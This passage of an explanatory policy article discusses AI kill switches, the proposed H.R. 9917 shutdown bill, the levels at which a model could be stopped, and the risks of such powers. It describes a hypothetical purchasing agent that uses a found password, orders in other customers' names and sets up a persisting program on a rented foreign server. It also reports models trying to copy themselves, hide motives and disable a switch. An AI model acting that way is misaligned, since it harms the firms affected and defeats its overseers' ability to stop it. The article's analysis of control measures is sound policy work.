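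California's legislators can introduce bills from 7 December, and the governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, has promised to work with them on "real shutdown authority". A federal law could limit what they pass. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act, a separate House bill, would stop states from adding their own duties on incident reporting and outside audits. One of its sponsors, Lori Trahan, has since published a summary that would let states keep stricter rules, but no new bill text had appeared by late November.

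### Where an order could take effect

An official who wants to stop an AI system has to decide what to switch off. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) points out that a powerful system runs on many computers, so there is no single plug to pull.

*AI Kill Switches*, by Feldgoise, Chavez, Ji and colleagues (2026) at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes several levels at which someone could intervene. Each level has an owner with the technical ability to act, who may not be the company that built the model. Each level also has narrow and broad actions, and the broad ones usually disrupt more people unconnected to the incident. The table gives examples, some from the paper, with the owner who would typically have to act.

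| Level | Narrow action | Broad action | Typical owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent software | End one agent's session | Halt every agent a firm uses | The firm or its software supplier |
| Model access | Suspend one account | Withdraw the model | The AI company |
| Network | Block one internet address | Disconnect many addresses | An internet provider |
| Data centre | Disconnect one chip | Cut power to the whole site | A cloud company |
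| Chip licence (proposed) | Refuse to renew one chip's licence | Refuse to renew all licences | A licensing body |

Suppose the purchasing agent finds a stationer's password in an old email, logs in to the stationer's system and starts placing orders in other customers' names. The office manager notices first, ends the agent's session and cancels its logins, which affects nobody else. Salesforce's MuleSoft sells a product for this, Agent Kill Switch, which can halt one request, one agent or a company's entire account and block the credentials its agents need.

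The stationer then reports the same thing from 400 other firms whose agents all use the same model. The office manager can't stop those agents, but the AI company can, by suspending the 400 accounts or blocking every request that matches the pattern. If it can't identify the pattern, it could withdraw the model instead. If 2 million firms use that model, about 5,000 would lose the service for each one whose agent misbehaved.

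By then, one agent has used a stolen login to rent a server abroad. It has left a program there that keeps placing orders with the help of a small model stored on the same server. Nothing the first AI company does to its own model will stop this program. An internet provider could block the server's address, but the program might move to another address, and the block would also take offline any harmless websites that share the original one. The cloud company that owns the server could turn it off if someone could tell it which server to look for. An order from DHS or California wouldn't bind a foreign cloud company, so officials would have to ask the authorities in that company's country for help.

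In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, proposed building an off switch into AI chips. A chip would run only while it had a valid operating licence. Officials could then stop a chip remotely, as long as they knew which chip to stop and it couldn't use a forged licence. Axios notes that versions of this technology exist but would need hardening against sophisticated attacks. The countries with access to the most advanced chips would also have to agree to build the switch into all of them.

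Feldgoise and colleagues advise officials to find out where an incident comes from, which action would stop it with the least disruption, who can take that action and how to check that it worked. In the stationery example, the right answer changed twice as the incident spread. H.R. 9917 would apply to the AI company but usually not to the internet provider or the server's owner, so it would have helped with the 400 accounts but done little about the program abroad.

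### Copies that nobody can recall

Some developers publish their models' weights so that anyone can download and run them. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, did this with its Kimi K3 model. If a published model turns out to be dangerous, the developer can take down the weights and ask other websites to do the same. Removing them stops new downloads from those sites, but it doesn't affect the copies that people already have.

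A model with a trillion parameters, each stored in one byte, takes up a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive and can be downloaded in a little over two hours at one gigabit per second. Someone who has the file can retrain the model to remove its safeguards. Running the model still takes several expensive chips, so cloud companies and chip makers could make it harder to use on a large scale, but they couldn't find every copy.

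An order to a developer can't delete model files on other people's computers. SB 1047 therefore limited the shutdown duty to copies that the developer controlled. H.R. 9917 tells DHS to consider how a company makes its weights available when DHS updates the definitions, but that wouldn't extend an order to those files. If officials are worried about a model whose weights will be published, they have to act before its release.

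A thief could also steal a copy of a model's weights, or a capable model could try to send its own weights elsewhere without its developer's permission. Semafor's *US lawmakers propose AI kill switch bill* warns that AI models have already been caught trying to copy themselves, hide their motives and disable a switch. Such an attempt may fail, and a stolen copy of a leading model would need a lot of hardware to run. Still, a company can shut down only the copies it can find, and an order that required it to preserve the weights would leave it at least one copy to guard.

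### Vague triggers and misuse

*Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Klaassen and Frazier, Lawfare, 2026) objects that nobody has settled who should order a shutdown, what it should switch off or when it would be justified. H.R. 9917 settles who, but it is weaker on when, because an unintended goal is enough for a finding and almost any serious software fault could be described as an unintended goal.

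A broad trigger would let a government punish a company it disliked. The Secretary would only need to consult two other officials, both from the same administration, and the company could be offline for a week before the Secretary had to answer its request. A court might pause the order sooner. California's proposal is narrower because officials step in only if the company refuses to deal with the problem itself. That protects a company that acts responsibly, but one that acts too slowly could claim for some time that it hadn't refused.

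Supporters say the bill would give officials a clear process for shutting down a model. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI told Roll Call that nothing now ensures that companies can shut down a model that gets out of control. The June shutdown strengthens the case for a clear process, because the Commerce Department took two models offline without having to make a finding, report to Congress or answer an appeal quickly, as the bill would require. But H.R. 9917 wouldn't repeal the export controls used in June, so the government could use them again if it found the bill's procedure inconvenient.

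### Hospitals and firms that depend on the model

Shutting down a model can also harm people who rely on it, so the safe state for an AI company, with its servers off, may not be safe for its users. Suppose a hospital's staff can answer 400 patients' messages a day with a model's help and 150 without it. If the company took the full 48 hours to appeal, the Secretary took another five days to answer, and the model was off throughout, 1,750 messages would be waiting at the end of the week, some of them urgent.

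H.R. 9917 partly addresses this by requiring DHS, when it writes the rules, to consider the risk to critical infrastructure and the option of moving customers to a backup system or an earlier version of the model. But an earlier version may have the same fault, and a backup works only if someone has tested it and it can serve everyone who needs it at once. TechTarget's *AI Kill Switch Act raises questions for CIOs* advises heads of IT to cover such interventions in their contracts before any law requires it. A hospital could also arrange access to a second company's model and practise using it for a day every few months.

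### The switch as a target

CyberScoop's opinion piece compares the proposed kill switch to the Clipper Chip, which the US National Security Agency developed in 1993 to encrypt communications while giving the government a way to read them. A researcher found a serious flaw in the chip the following year. The article argues that a kill switch would also be a deliberate weakness that attackers could use to take down banks, power grids and water systems that come to depend on AI agents.

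The comparison is weak because the 1994 flaw let users keep the government out. It is a better warning about a switch that fails when officials need it than about one that criminals hijack. A company that hosts a model can already turn it off, as Anthropic did in June. The bill might add a faster and simpler way to do so, which would give criminals something worth stealing. OpenAI's agents obtained credentials for a security tool in July, so a company would need to keep its kill switch credentials where its own models can't reach them. It could also require two people to approve a full shutdown, which would delay it by a few minutes.

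Customers may worry more about whoever is authorized to shut a model down than about thieves. In September 2026 a US federal appeals court voted 2–1 to uphold the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk. The dispute began when Anthropic sought assurances that the military wouldn't use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. The ruling still stood in mid-November, although Anthropic had asked the full court to rehear the case. A federal court in California had found a parallel designation unconstitutional in August.

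H.R. 9917 would require developers to keep that kind of influence over their models. The two positions are compatible if the military runs its own isolated copies and everyone else uses hosted ones. But then an order to the developer wouldn't stop the military's copies. The commanders using them would have to be willing to switch them off.

Foreign governments have a similar worry about Washington. According to CyberScoop's article, they would have little reason to run American agents if the developer had to keep a remote switch ready, and Europe is already developing alternatives. The June order, aimed at foreign nationals, gave foreign governments a practical reason to develop them. If they respond by running published models on their own servers, a US shutdown order will reach fewer of the systems that people use.
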